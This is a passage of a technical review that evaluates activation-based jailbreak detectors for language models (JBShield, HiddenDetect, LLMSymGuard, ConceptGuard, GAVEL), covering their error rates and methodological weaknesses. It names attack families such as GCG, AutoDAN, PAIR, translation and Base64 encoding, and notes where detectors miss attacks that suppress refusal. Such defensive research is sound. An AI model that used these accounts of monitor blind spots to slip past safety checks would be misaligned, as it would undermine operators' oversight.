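Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on 850 jailbreak prompts in which they had replaced the harmful content with harmless content. It wrongly flagged 3% of them on Llama 2 7B, 7% on Llama 3 8B and 9% on Vicuna-7B, but 81% on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. On those two models, the toxic test apparently responded to the form of a jailbreak even without a harmful request. JBShield flagged only 2%, on average, of harmless prompts that sound toxic. Those prompts don't have the form of a jailbreak, so the jailbreak test can rule them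 out even if the toxic test doesn't.

### What the vocabulary tokens show

Zhang and colleagues translate a concept direction into words to find out what it represents. A language model has an output matrix, with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, that it normally uses to choose the next token. Multiplying the direction by this matrix gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description. These are the top four tokens for several directions in Mistral-7B.

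| Direction | Prompts behind it | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Plainly harmful | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical |
| Jailbreak | PAIR, rewritten by a language model | yes, sure, Sure, Subject |
| Jailbreak | AutoDAN, role-play templates | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
| Jailbreak | Base64, encoded text | decode, interpretation, received, reception |
| Jailbreak | GCG, optimised by software | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |

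The words associated with plainly harmful prompts fit the name "toxic" fairly well, though they suggest a warning more than harm. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding tokens are "Sorry", "cannot", "I" and "sorry", which look like the start of a refusal, so the direction might measure how likely the model is to refuse.

The name "jailbreak" has less support. "Yes" and "sure" suggest a tendency to comply, but "character" and "decode" describe the format of the attack, and the tokens for GCG describe no recognisable concept. The researchers also removed unreadable characters from these lists, so the raw output is less tidy. For the SAA attack, the toxic direction's top tokens include "sure" and "assured", which fit the name "jailbreak" better.

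Ideally, the two prompts in each pair used to find a concept direction would differ only in that concept, but Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical with real datasets and pair prompts at random. Their harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and their harmful ones from two safety benchmarks, so any consistent difference in style between the collections becomes part of the toxic direction. Similarly, the jailbreak direction captures whatever distinguishes one kind of jailbreak from a plain request, including its template.

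Changing a model's activations along the toxic and jailbreak directions also changes its behaviour, which is not true of every decodable direction. After JBShield detects a jailbreak, a companion method adds the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction. This reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%, compared with 12 or 13% when only one of the two changes was made. But adding a direction that represents "about to refuse" would also make the model refuse more, so the experiment can't show that the "toxic" direction represents toxicity.

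### Results by model and attack

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models and nine sets of jailbreak attempts. For each model and attack, they calibrated it on 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts, then tested it on what they describe as equal numbers of other jailbreak and harmless prompts. The table gives F1 scores, with the average for Llama Guard in the last column.

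| Attack set | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP (shared online by users) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| GCG (optimised by software) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| SAA (optimised by software) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AutoDAN (templates) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
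| PAIR (templates) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| DrAttack (indirect wording) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Puzzler (indirect wording) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Base64 (encoding) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

JBShield has an average F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67 on equal numbers of jailbreak and harmless prompts. JBShield's lead is largest on translated and encoded attacks, whose text looks least like a harmful request. Llama Guard scores higher on a few combinations of attack and model, such as DrAttack on Mistral-7B, where it scores 0.91.

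The other baselines were much weaker. A filter for improbable text caught most of the Zulu prompts and many of the GCG prompts, but hardly any others. GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients, reached 0.98 on some attacks against the Llama models and zero on others. Asking the model to check its own answer for harm failed almost completely on the two Vicuna models.

Zhang and colleagues also report an average "accuracy" of 0.95 for JBShield. This can't be ordinary accuracy on an equal mix of jailbreak attempts and other prompts, because several baselines score 0.00 and a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.50. The baseline scores are consistent with "accuracy" meaning the share of jailbreak attempts detected. If it means the same for JBShield, false alarms explain why JBShield has an "accuracy" of 1.00 but an F1 score of only 0.75 for Puzzler attacks on Vicuna-13B.

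The size of the calibration set affects how well some attacks are detected. On Mistral-7B, the F1 score for PAIR was 0.18 with 10 prompts of each kind, 0.84 with 20 and 0.86 with 30, then fell to 0.80 with 50. For IJP, it fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts to 0.84 with 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting. Chance may also contribute, since they warn in the appendix to their code that results vary with the random choice of calibration prompts.

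### One jailbreak direction for each attack family

In the main results, JBShield's jailbreak direction always comes from the same kind of attack as the test prompts. The score of 0.99 for Zulu on Mistral-7B depends on the operator having already collected 30 jailbreak prompts translated into Zulu. Llama Guard received no such examples, so the comparison favours JBShield.

Zhang and colleagues used Mistral-7B to test how well the directions carry over from one kind of attack to another. F1 scores were above 0.86 in most cases. JBShield detected AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 prompts with scores above 0.90 whichever attack they had used for calibration. Puzzler was the exception, with scores below 0.2, which they attribute to false alarms. They also calibrated JBShield on 30 prompts that users had shared online and that had fooled all five models. On 70 more such prompts, it scored between 0.78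 and 0.88, depending on the model.

In practice, an operator doesn't know which attack is coming and would probably need several jailbreak directions at once, so false alarms could add up. If nine directions each flagged a different 1% of harmless prompts, the combined false positive rate would be 9%. Using a single direction for all attacks avoids this problem, but the mixed results for user-shared prompts suggest that it would detect fewer attacks.

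### Detectors that read activations without a jailbreak concept

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) present a detector for models that take images as well as text. It goes from words to activations rather than the reverse. The researchers collected words these models often use when refusing harmful requests, then added related words that the models' inner layers favoured on the same requests. The final 20 tokens include "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "deadly".

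HiddenDetect multiplies the last token's activations at each layer by the output matrix, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. It compares these logits with a "refusal vector" that has a 1 for each of the 20 listed tokens and a 0 for every other token. The cosine similarity then simplifies to

refusal score = (sum of the 20 logits) / (√20 × length of the logit vector)

The score is high when the layer gives more weight to the listed words than to the rest of the vocabulary. HiddenDetect sums the scores across a range of layers and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose the layers using only six safe and six unsafe prompts, keeping the range in which the two groups differed more than they did at the final layer.

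Across four test sets, the average AUROC was 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL. The best competing method in each case scored about 0.1 lower. Using only selected layers instead of all of them raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.83 on one set of images containing harmful text. However, the harmless images came from a general test of visual skills and the harmful ones from jailbreak collections, so some of the separation may reflect the kind of image rather than its harmfulness. The text results are better controlled, because half of the harmless questions in one text set imitate the format of the attacks.

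Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produce a weaker refusal signal than direct requests, and that the signal peaks at a later layer. Attacks with later peaks also succeeded more often. The most successful attacks may therefore be the hardest to catch for detectors that measure refusal, such as HiddenDetect.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, make no attempt to name what they measure. They stack the activations of many prompts at one layer into a three-dimensional block, in which *x*(*n*, *t*, *k*) is the *k*-th number for token *t* of prompt *n*. Tensor decomposition then approximates the block as a sum of 20 patterns:

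*x*(*n*, *t*, *k*) ≈ *a*₁(*n*) *b*₁(*t*) *c*₁(*k*) + … + *a*₂₀(*n*) *b*₂₀(*t*) *c*₂₀(*k*)

Each pattern combines a profile over token positions, *b*, with a profile over activation dimensions, *c*. The weight *a* measures how strongly the pattern appears in a given prompt. This reduces each prompt to 20 weights per layer, which a small classifier uses to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

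Kadali and Papalexakis report high F1 scores for all eight models, though only as plotted curves. Jailbreaks separate from other prompts at early layers, and they do so even in models that never had safety training. This suggests that the classifier doesn't depend on a learned tendency to refuse. It may instead recognise the style of the prompts, as the probes in *False Sense of Security* did. Most of the jailbreaks in the data use role-play or tell the model to ignore its rules, and none come from automated optimisation.

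The researchers also used the classifier's scores to choose which layers one model would skip. Skipping them blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless answers. These figures can't be compared with detection rates because they measure the effect of changing how the model runs.

| Detector | What it measures | Named concepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Similarity to two directions | "Toxic" and "jailbreak" | Flags if both tests pass |
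| HiddenDetect | Preference for 20 listed words | Refusal | Flags if the total is high enough |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Weights of 20 patterns | None | Comes from a trained classifier |

Only JBShield gives the operator a rule that uses more than one concept. Anyone can inspect the word list behind HiddenDetect's verdicts, but the method can't distinguish a jailbreak attempt from a plainly harmful request. The tensor method applies an opaque classifier to activations.

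### Refusal depends on more than harmfulness

*Minionese* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Arditi and colleagues found evidence that a single direction controlled refusal. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later experiments show that this direction is distinct from harmfulness.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the fixed markers that chat software adds after it. Activations at the request's last token cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the markers cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%. Steering the model along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects on a specially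 designed task, so the two directions differ in more than position.

JBShield reads the last token of the whole input. If that token is one of the markers, the toxic direction probably contains a good deal of refusal, which would explain the "Sorry" and "cannot" in Llama 2.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar separation in a multilingual model. The signal for harm is strongest in the middle layers, while the change that produces a refusal grows towards the final layers. The two directions are nearly orthogonal at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The harm signal is also weak, with mean scores for harmful and harmless prompts only 0.95 standard deviations apart at its best layer. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, which is too low for a detector that relies on this direction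 alone.

Refusal also has several parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do. The directions differ, though the safety-related ones resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Using sparse autoencoders, the paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the categories, alongside features specific to each.

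*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that a model uses largely the same direction to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions it doesn't know the answer to. Directions derived from safety refusals transfer to knowledge-based refusals better than the reverse. A detector that measures only refusal could therefore flag a harmless question about an obscure person.

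Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, conclude from earlier studies that harmfulness is only one of several internal concepts that determine refusal. They cite a finding that models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, which supports testing for something besides toxicity, as JBShield does. But they argue, and try to show by explaining individual jailbreaks, that different attacks strengthen or suppress different concepts. If so, "jailbreak" may not be one concept with one direction, and an operator would have to recalibrate JBShield whenever attackers found a new way to suppress refusal.

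## Logical rules over sparse autoencoder features

JBShield needs two contrasting groups of prompts for every concept it measures, which becomes laborious if jailbreaks involve many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of features from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) used this method in *LLMSymGuard* to build a jailbreak detector for a small Llama model. They turned the features into predicates and compared five symbolic rules for combining them.

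### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes a key barrier to interpreting language models as polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE rewrites the vector as a longer list of features, in the hope that each will stand for a single concept.

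The encoder, the first half of an SAE, computes the strength of each feature *i* from the activation vector *h*:

*f*ᵢ = JumpReLU(*w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

Each feature has its own weights *w*ᵢ and constant *b*ᵢ. JumpReLU is a function that keeps a number if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with 0, so most features can be inactive on any given token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

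*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Here each *d*ᵢ is a direction in activation space and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = (length of (*h* − *ĥ*))² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The squared length is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The number λ controls how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

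Suppose *h* is (3, 4), *c* is zero, and the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild *h* exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The sparsity penalty is 7λ with two active features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. If texts about fraud often produce vectors along (0.6, 0.8), that feature may come to represent fraud.

The loss doesn't refer to fraud, though, or to any other concept an operator might want to detect. Kulkarni (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that users have to search through whatever features the SAE discovers, which may not suit the task. The SAE can also lose information that a detector needs. *LLMSymGuard* doesn't compare its features with the raw activations, but *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* reports that probes on SAE features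 did worse than probes on raw activations in all four models it covers.

### From 8,192 features to 134

Aswal and Hudelot worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose activation vectors have 2,048 numbers, and gave the SAE four times as many features (8,192). For training texts, they took 1,500 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks, had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as disguised, indirect questions, and kept only the questions that drew a harmful answer.

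SAE training covered about 1.2 million tokens, or 819 for each of the original 1,500 prompts. The prompts are presumably much shorter than that, so training probably repeated them many times.

The researchers then removed 7,719 "dead" features, whose average activation was at most 0.005, which left 473. Next they removed 339 "junk" features, which respond mainly to punctuation, common words or stock phrases. This left 134 "rich" features, which respond to meaningful words. One junk feature fired on the word "here" in an opening phrase that all the prompts shared. One rich feature fired on text about crime, law enforcement and evading the police.

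To separate junk features from rich ones, Aswal and Hudelot took the 100 tokens on which each feature was most active and measured how varied and how long they were, and how many were common function words. The features formed two clusters, which largely matched GPT-4.1's labels for the individual features.

Removing features with a low average strength can also remove useful ones. A feature that has a strength of 2 on one token in a thousand, and 0 on the rest, averages 0.002 and counts as dead, even if those tokens always concern a rare and dangerous subject. Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that some dead features may be valuable.

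The more serious problem is that the SAE was trained only on harmful texts, so it learned how harmful prompts differ from one another. The researchers then kept features whose tokens were meaningful. Neither step tested whether a feature was more active on harmful text than on harmless text. One published rich feature is most active on tokens such as "systems", "market", "vulnerabilities", "prices" and "instructions", which could easily come from a business report.

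*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* selects features by contrast, as JBShield does with directions. It compares a model's features on the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak text around it, and keeps those that differ significantly in a statistical test. It then changes these features to make the model safer, so its results don't measure detection.

### Features that respond to several kinds of harm

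Aswal and Hudelot tried to assign each rich feature to categories of harm. They found the prompts that produced its ten strongest activations, looked up the harm labels of those prompts, and used GPT-4.1 to group the labels into broad categories.

| Kind of harm | Rich features assigned to it | Share of the 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and other dangerous acts | 131 | 98% |
| Hatred or discrimination | 87 | 65% |
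| Breaches of privacy or data security | 74 | 55% |
| False or misleading information | 70 | 52% |
| Risks to users' mental health or safety | 34 | 25% |
| None of these | 27 | 20% |

Each feature belongs to about three categories on average, and none belongs to only one. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the SAE has only partly solved polysemanticity. They attribute the largest category's 131 features to the large number of prompt labels it contains.

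The method of assignment could produce this pattern by itself. If 32% of the training prompts concerned illegal activities, ten prompts chosen at random would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.68¹⁰ = 0.98

A feature with no connection to crime would therefore have a 98% chance of landing in that category, and 131 of 134 is also 98%. A feature may also respond to one clear concept, such as money, that occurs in many kinds of harmful request, including those about fraud, trafficking and bribery. The table doesn't show whether a feature is of this kind or responds to several unrelated concepts. In either case, an operator who sees that the feature has fired learns little about the kind of harm involved.

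### From features to a verdict

Each rich feature *r* becomes a predicate, which is true at token *t* if the feature's strength there exceeds a threshold τᵣ. The researchers tried several ways of setting the thresholds. The one that worked best for most rules uses the feature's mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ on the training data:

τᵣ = μᵣ + γσᵣ

For a feature with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a γ of 2.5 gives a threshold of 0.27. A strength of 0.4 exceeds this threshold, so the predicate is true and the feature is said to fire.

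Once the thresholds are set, the detector doesn't need the decoder or the other 8,058 features. Computing 134 features takes about 550,000 operations per token, close to the number for Anthropic's linear probe. Each predicate is much like a linear probe, since it compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, but its weights come from the SAE rather than from labels for harm.

A symbolic rule then combines the predicates. Aswal and Hudelot give its general form as several groups of predicates, where the rule blocks the prompt if every predicate in at least one group is true. An invented rule of this kind might be

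("bank" AND "deceive") OR ("weapon" AND "instructions")

The request for a message that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords would satisfy the first group. A bank's leaflet warning customers about such messages might also satisfy it, because the rule checks which subjects are present, not the writer's intent.

Kumar and Ahuja, citing earlier work, say that different categories of harmful request may rely on different concepts to trigger refusal. An operator could therefore write a separate group for each category. However, Aswal and Hudelot left rules for particular kinds of harm to future work, and the five rules they tested treat all 134 features as interchangeable.

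| Detector | When it blocks a prompt | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-AND | Every feature fires somewhere in the prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Simple-OR | Any feature fires on any token | 92.8% | 91.2% | 0.65 |
| At-least-k | The features fire at least 8 times in total | 82.8% | 41.2% | 0.74 |
| Token-Vote-p | At least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% | 0.79 |
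| Total-Fire-Threshold | The features fire at least 10 times in total | 70.0% | 23.6% | 0.72 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | The guard model judges the prompt unsafe | 39.2% | 0.0% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | The model itself refuses or evades | 21.6% | 1.6% | 0.35 |

For the last row, the paper calls the true positive rate "ASR", short for attack safety rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model blocks. In most other papers, ASR means attack success rate, where lower is better. The model's ASR of 21.6% means it blocked 54 of the 250 harmful prompts.

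The paper gives At-least-k and Total-Fire-Threshold the same formula, although judging by their names, one should count distinct features and the other every firing. Both use a γ of 3, and the rule that requires more firings blocks fewer prompts of both kinds. Their results therefore look like those of a single rule at two settings.

Token-Vote-p scores best on the researchers' measure, true positive rate minus false positive rate. They suggest that it works because each feature responds to several things. If one feature responds to fraud and medicine, and another to fraud and gardening, both firing on the same token points to fraud. The rule accepts any eight of the 134 features, so writing it in the general form, with a separate group for every possible set of eight, would take about 2.1 trillion groups for each token. The rule is easy to state as a count, but nobody has checked what most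 of those combinations mean.

### How errors pass through AND and OR

Probability explains why the two extreme rules fail. Suppose a detector has three predicates, each true of 5% of harmless prompts and 90% of jailbreak attempts, with independent errors. Requiring all three to be true would flag 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of harmless prompts, while requiring at least one would flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

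| Rule | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One predicate alone | 5% | 90% |
| All three (AND) | 0.0125% | 72.9% |
| Any of the three (OR) | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% | 97.2% |

Joining predicates with AND nearly eliminates false alarms, but the rule then misses any jailbreak attempt for which even one predicate fails. Joining them with OR catches almost every attempt, but the rule accumulates the false alarms of all its predicates.

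With 134 predicates and the same 5% error rate, OR would flag 99.9% of harmless prompts. AND would catch only 26% of jailbreak attempts even if each predicate were true of 99% of them. In practice, the features in *LLMSymGuard* respond to different subjects, so no prompt is likely to activate them all.

Simple-OR is even more prone to false alarms because it checks every feature on every token. For a 20-token prompt, it makes 134 × 20 = 2,680 checks. If the checks were independent, a false alarm on about one in 1,100 would flag 91.2% of harmless prompts, the rate that Aswal and Hudelot observed. Simple-OR flagged only four more harmful prompts than harmless ones, so a single firing is almost no evidence that a prompt is harmful.

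Counting how many predicates are true can work better than requiring all of them or accepting any one. In the table above, requiring two of three gives fewer false alarms and catches more attacks than using a single predicate. As with Anthropic's combination of probe and text classifier, the improvement depends on the predicates making different mistakes. If all three were always true of the same prompts, every row of the table would show 5% false alarms and 90% of attacks caught.

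SAE features may not be independent. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues object that the standard sparsity penalty treats them as independent, while refusal and harmful compliance seem to depend on structure spread across the activation space.

The results for Token-Vote-p suggest the same thing. If each of the 134 features fired independently on 1% of tokens, eight or more would fire together on about 7 tokens in 100,000. Only about 0.14% of 20-token prompts would contain such a token, but the rule flagged 21.6% of the harmless prompts. The features must either fire on far more than 1% of tokens in harmless text or tend to fire together. An operator therefore can't predict a rule's error rates by multiplying those of its predicates, and has to measure the whole rule on realistic prompts.

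### How far the test results can be trusted

Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset and 250 harmless, general-purpose questions that GPT-4.1 wrote. With these sample sizes, each rate for Token-Vote-p has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Its false positive rate was 21.6%, compared with 23.6% for Total-Fire-Threshold. That is a difference of five prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

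The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings on the test set. They searched over thresholds and counts for each rule and reported the combination with the largest difference between true and false positive rates. They don't mention a separate set of prompts for this search, and the only harmless prompts they describe are the 250 in the test. Choosing the best of many results favours settings that happen to suit the test prompts.

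By a rough calculation, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so the best of ten equally good, independent settings would look about 5.6 points better than it really was. The actual settings share the same prompts, which probably makes the effect smaller for the same number of settings, but the search may have covered more than ten. The difference is 57.2 points for Token-Vote-p and 39.2 for Llama Guard, and luck in choosing the settings is unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap.

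A bigger concern is that the harmful and harmless test prompts may differ in more than harmfulness. GPT-4.1 rewrote the harmful requests as disguised questions, in the same way as the training prompts. The paper does not make clear whether the harmless questions were also rewritten. If they were not, a rule could score well by recognising the style of the disguise. Longer prompts also give the features more chances to fire, so a rule that counts firings might flag disguised requests simply because they are longer than ordinary questions.

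Llama Guard had no training on this disguise, so the comparison favours *LLMSymGuard*, much as JBShield's calibration favoured JBShield. Llama Guard flagged none of the 250 harmless questions, while *LLMSymGuard*'s Token-Vote-p flagged 54, though Llama Guard's true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Aswal and Hudelot describe their false positive rates as competitively low, but few operators could refuse a fifth of harmless questions. The harmless questions were also fairly easy, because they were general-purpose and did not focus on alarming-sounding prompts such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

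The researchers argue that their method preserves the model's capabilities because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, users don't see the answers that the rule blocks.

The test also covers only one small model and one style of disguise. It includes no encoded text or software-optimised attacks, both of which were in JBShield's evaluation. The paper says the study was limited to successful jailbreaks, but the model itself blocked 54 of the harmful test prompts, so the researchers seem to have filtered only the training data this way.

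All the features come from the attention step of the model's first layer, where each token has received information from earlier tokens only once. The activations at "passwords" can reflect that "bank" came earlier, but the model has done little of the computation needed to infer that the writer wants to deceive someone. Aswal and Hudelot chose this layer because early layers capture simple features, which they considered suitable for a proof of concept. They plan to study other layers, where concepts may interact. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the signal for harm was strongest in the middle layers.

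They also suspect that an SAE can only find meaningful jailbreak concepts in a model that has had safety training, though they have not tested this. The separation that Kadali and Papalexakis found in models without such training doesn't show whether they are right, because it may reflect the style of the prompts rather than concepts a person could name.

### ConceptGuard and the move to a linear classifier

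Aswal and Hudelot revised their design in December 2025 and renamed it ConceptGuard. The revised system scores the SAE features with a linear classifier instead of a logical rule. In general, such a classifier works like a linear probe, but with features in place of activations:

score = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₀

It flags the prompt if the score is above 0. The weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and the constant *a*₀, come from training.

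This formula can reproduce the simple rules. For three binary features, each with a weight of 1, a constant of −2.5 gives AND, −0.5 gives OR, and −1.5 gives "at least two of the three". Unlike those rules, a linear classifier can give more weight to features that are better evidence of harm, and a negative weight to features more common in harmless text. For example, a feature for customer advice could lower the score of the bank's leaflet. That would address the main weakness of the August design, in which every rich feature counted equally towards blocking a prompt.

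A linear classifier can't express every logical rule, however. Suppose it gives the predicates in "(A and B) or (C and D)" the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and flags a prompt when the weights of the true predicates add up to at least *s*. It must flag prompts where only A and B are true, or only C and D, so *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* must each be at least *s*, and all four weights must add up to at least 2*s*. It must not flag prompts where only A and C are true, or only B and D, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* must each be less than *s*, and the four weights must add up to less than 2*s*. No weights can satisfy both conditions. An operator who wants a separate combination of concepts for each kind of harm therefore needs a logical rule or a more complex classifier.

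We can explain a logical rule's decision by identifying which group of predicates was true, but explaining a linear classifier's decision requires listing how much each feature raised or lowered the score. With 134 features, many small contributions could together decide the outcome, in which case no short list would fully explain it.

Without JumpReLU, the weighted sum of features would reduce to a weighted sum of activations, which is an ordinary linear probe. Unlike with a probe, someone reading the verdict can look up what each feature responds to, but this advantage depends on how reliable the features' names are. Li, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that a name is accurate only if the feature behaves consistently when the input changes slightly.

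## Rules over trained concept detectors

In GAVEL (Rozenfeld et al., ICLR 2026), a person first decides which concepts a rule requires, and a classifier then learns to recognise them in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may lack a concept that an operator needs, because researchers find its features first and name them afterwards. People also write GAVEL's rules, whereas *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) learns short Boolean rules over SAE features from labelled examples.

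### Cognitive elements and the texts that elicit them

Rozenfeld and colleagues call their concepts cognitive elements. Each describes either something the model is doing at a particular token, such as making a threat, or a topic it is dealing with, such as taxation. They use 23 elements in four groups. SQL, which appears in two of them, is a language for querying databases.

| Group | Elements |
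|---|---|
| Directives to the user | Buy, Click/Enter, Download/Install, Go Somewhere, Grant/Approve, Provide/Give, Send/Transfer |
| Tasks | Create Content, Build Trust, SQL Query Crafting |
| Behaviours | Engage Emotionally, Threaten, Spreading Hate Speech, Masquerade as Human, Sycophantic, Conspiratorial |
| Topics | Taxation, Incorrect SQL Syntax, Electoral Politics, Personal Information, Payment Tools, LGBTQ+, Ethnoracial Identity |

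The researchers advise starting with one concrete kind of misuse, such as an automated phone scam, and choosing a few elements that describe it. With elements that are too narrow, a rule against hate speech has to list every variant, while overly broad elements cause the same false alarms as a general label like "cybercrime".

Each element needs a set of short example texts, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for Threaten. GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, and the classifier learned from 300 per element.

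Simply running these texts through the model gave activations that matched the intended element only weakly. The researchers therefore prompt the model to think about the element, such as making threats, while revising the text, and they record the activations at the tokens it generates. Elements were easier to detect with this method than when the model only read the text or revised it without being told the element. The activations may partly reflect the instruction to think about threats, which is absent from a real conversation containing a threat.

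### Attention outputs and the element classifier

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) step, which processes each token separately. GAVEL records the attention outputs. On Mistral-7B, it takes them from layers 13 to 26 and joins them into one vector per token. With 4,000 numbers per layer, that vector would have 56,000.

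Rozenfeld and colleagues chose attention outputs after comparing them with activations from inside the MLP step. GAVEL detected 95.5% of misuse on average with attention outputs and 82.3% with MLP activations. Much of the gap comes from one category, racist content, where the rates were 100% and 31%. Without that category, the averages are 95.0% and 88.8%. GAVEL also flagged 20.4% of a set of benign conversations when it used MLP activations, compared with 1.0% when it used attention outputs. MLP activations have four times as many values per layer, so a classifier trained on a few hundred texts per element may overfit them more easily.

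The classifier is a small recurrent neural network, which processes tokens in order and carries information forward as it goes. It reads segments of five tokens and gives each element its own probability. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so it can detect several elements at the same token. In "Reply with your password or lose your account", the classifier could detect Threaten, Provide/Give and Personal Information together.

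The training labels never include such a combination, because each example text is labelled with only one element. "You will regret this unless you pay me" is labelled as Threaten and, in effect, as not containing Send/Transfer, although it demands money. The classifier still learned to assign several elements at the same time, and did so at least once in 54% of the conversations that Rozenfeld and colleagues examined. They didn't check these overlaps against token-by-token labels, so we don't know how many are correct.

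### From elements to a verdict on phishing

A GAVEL rule consists of a condition and an action. The condition can use AND, OR and NOT. The action can stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one or steer its activations, though the experiments cover only detection. In words, the paper's rule against phishing is

refuse if the model is creating content AND (the reader is told to click OR to grant access OR to give personal information)

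Suppose a user asks for a text message that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords, and the model starts to write it. The table gives invented values for the highest probability each element has reached so far.

| Element in the rule | Highest probability | Threshold | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating content | 0.97 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Directive to click | 0.08 | 0.50 | No |
| Directive to grant access | 0.11 | 0.50 | No |
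| Directive to give personal information | 0.93 | 0.50 | Yes |

The part in brackets is true because one of its three elements is present. Creating content is also present, so the whole condition is true and the system refuses.

The formula that Rozenfeld and colleagues list for the phishing rule doesn't quite match the rule's wording. It uses Provide/Give instead of Grant/Approve, and it treats Personal Information as a topic rather than a directive. The presence of sensitive personal data is therefore enough to satisfy the second half of the formula, so a request to improve a CV that includes a home address could trigger the rule.

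A reviewer can find and correct this kind of mistake because the rule is written down. GAVEL also shows which tokens triggered each element, but the element classifier is still opaque. A reviewer might see that Provide/Give correctly fired on "reply with your password", but if it fired on "reply by Friday", the reviewer would not be able to tell why from the classifier's three recurrent layers.

Neither version of the rule requires deception, so a newsletter that asks readers to click a link to renew their subscription satisfies both. Yet Rozenfeld and colleagues report no false alarms on 500 benign conversations related to phishing. Either few of those conversations contained instructions like the newsletter's, or the classifier has learned something narrower than the names of its elements suggest.

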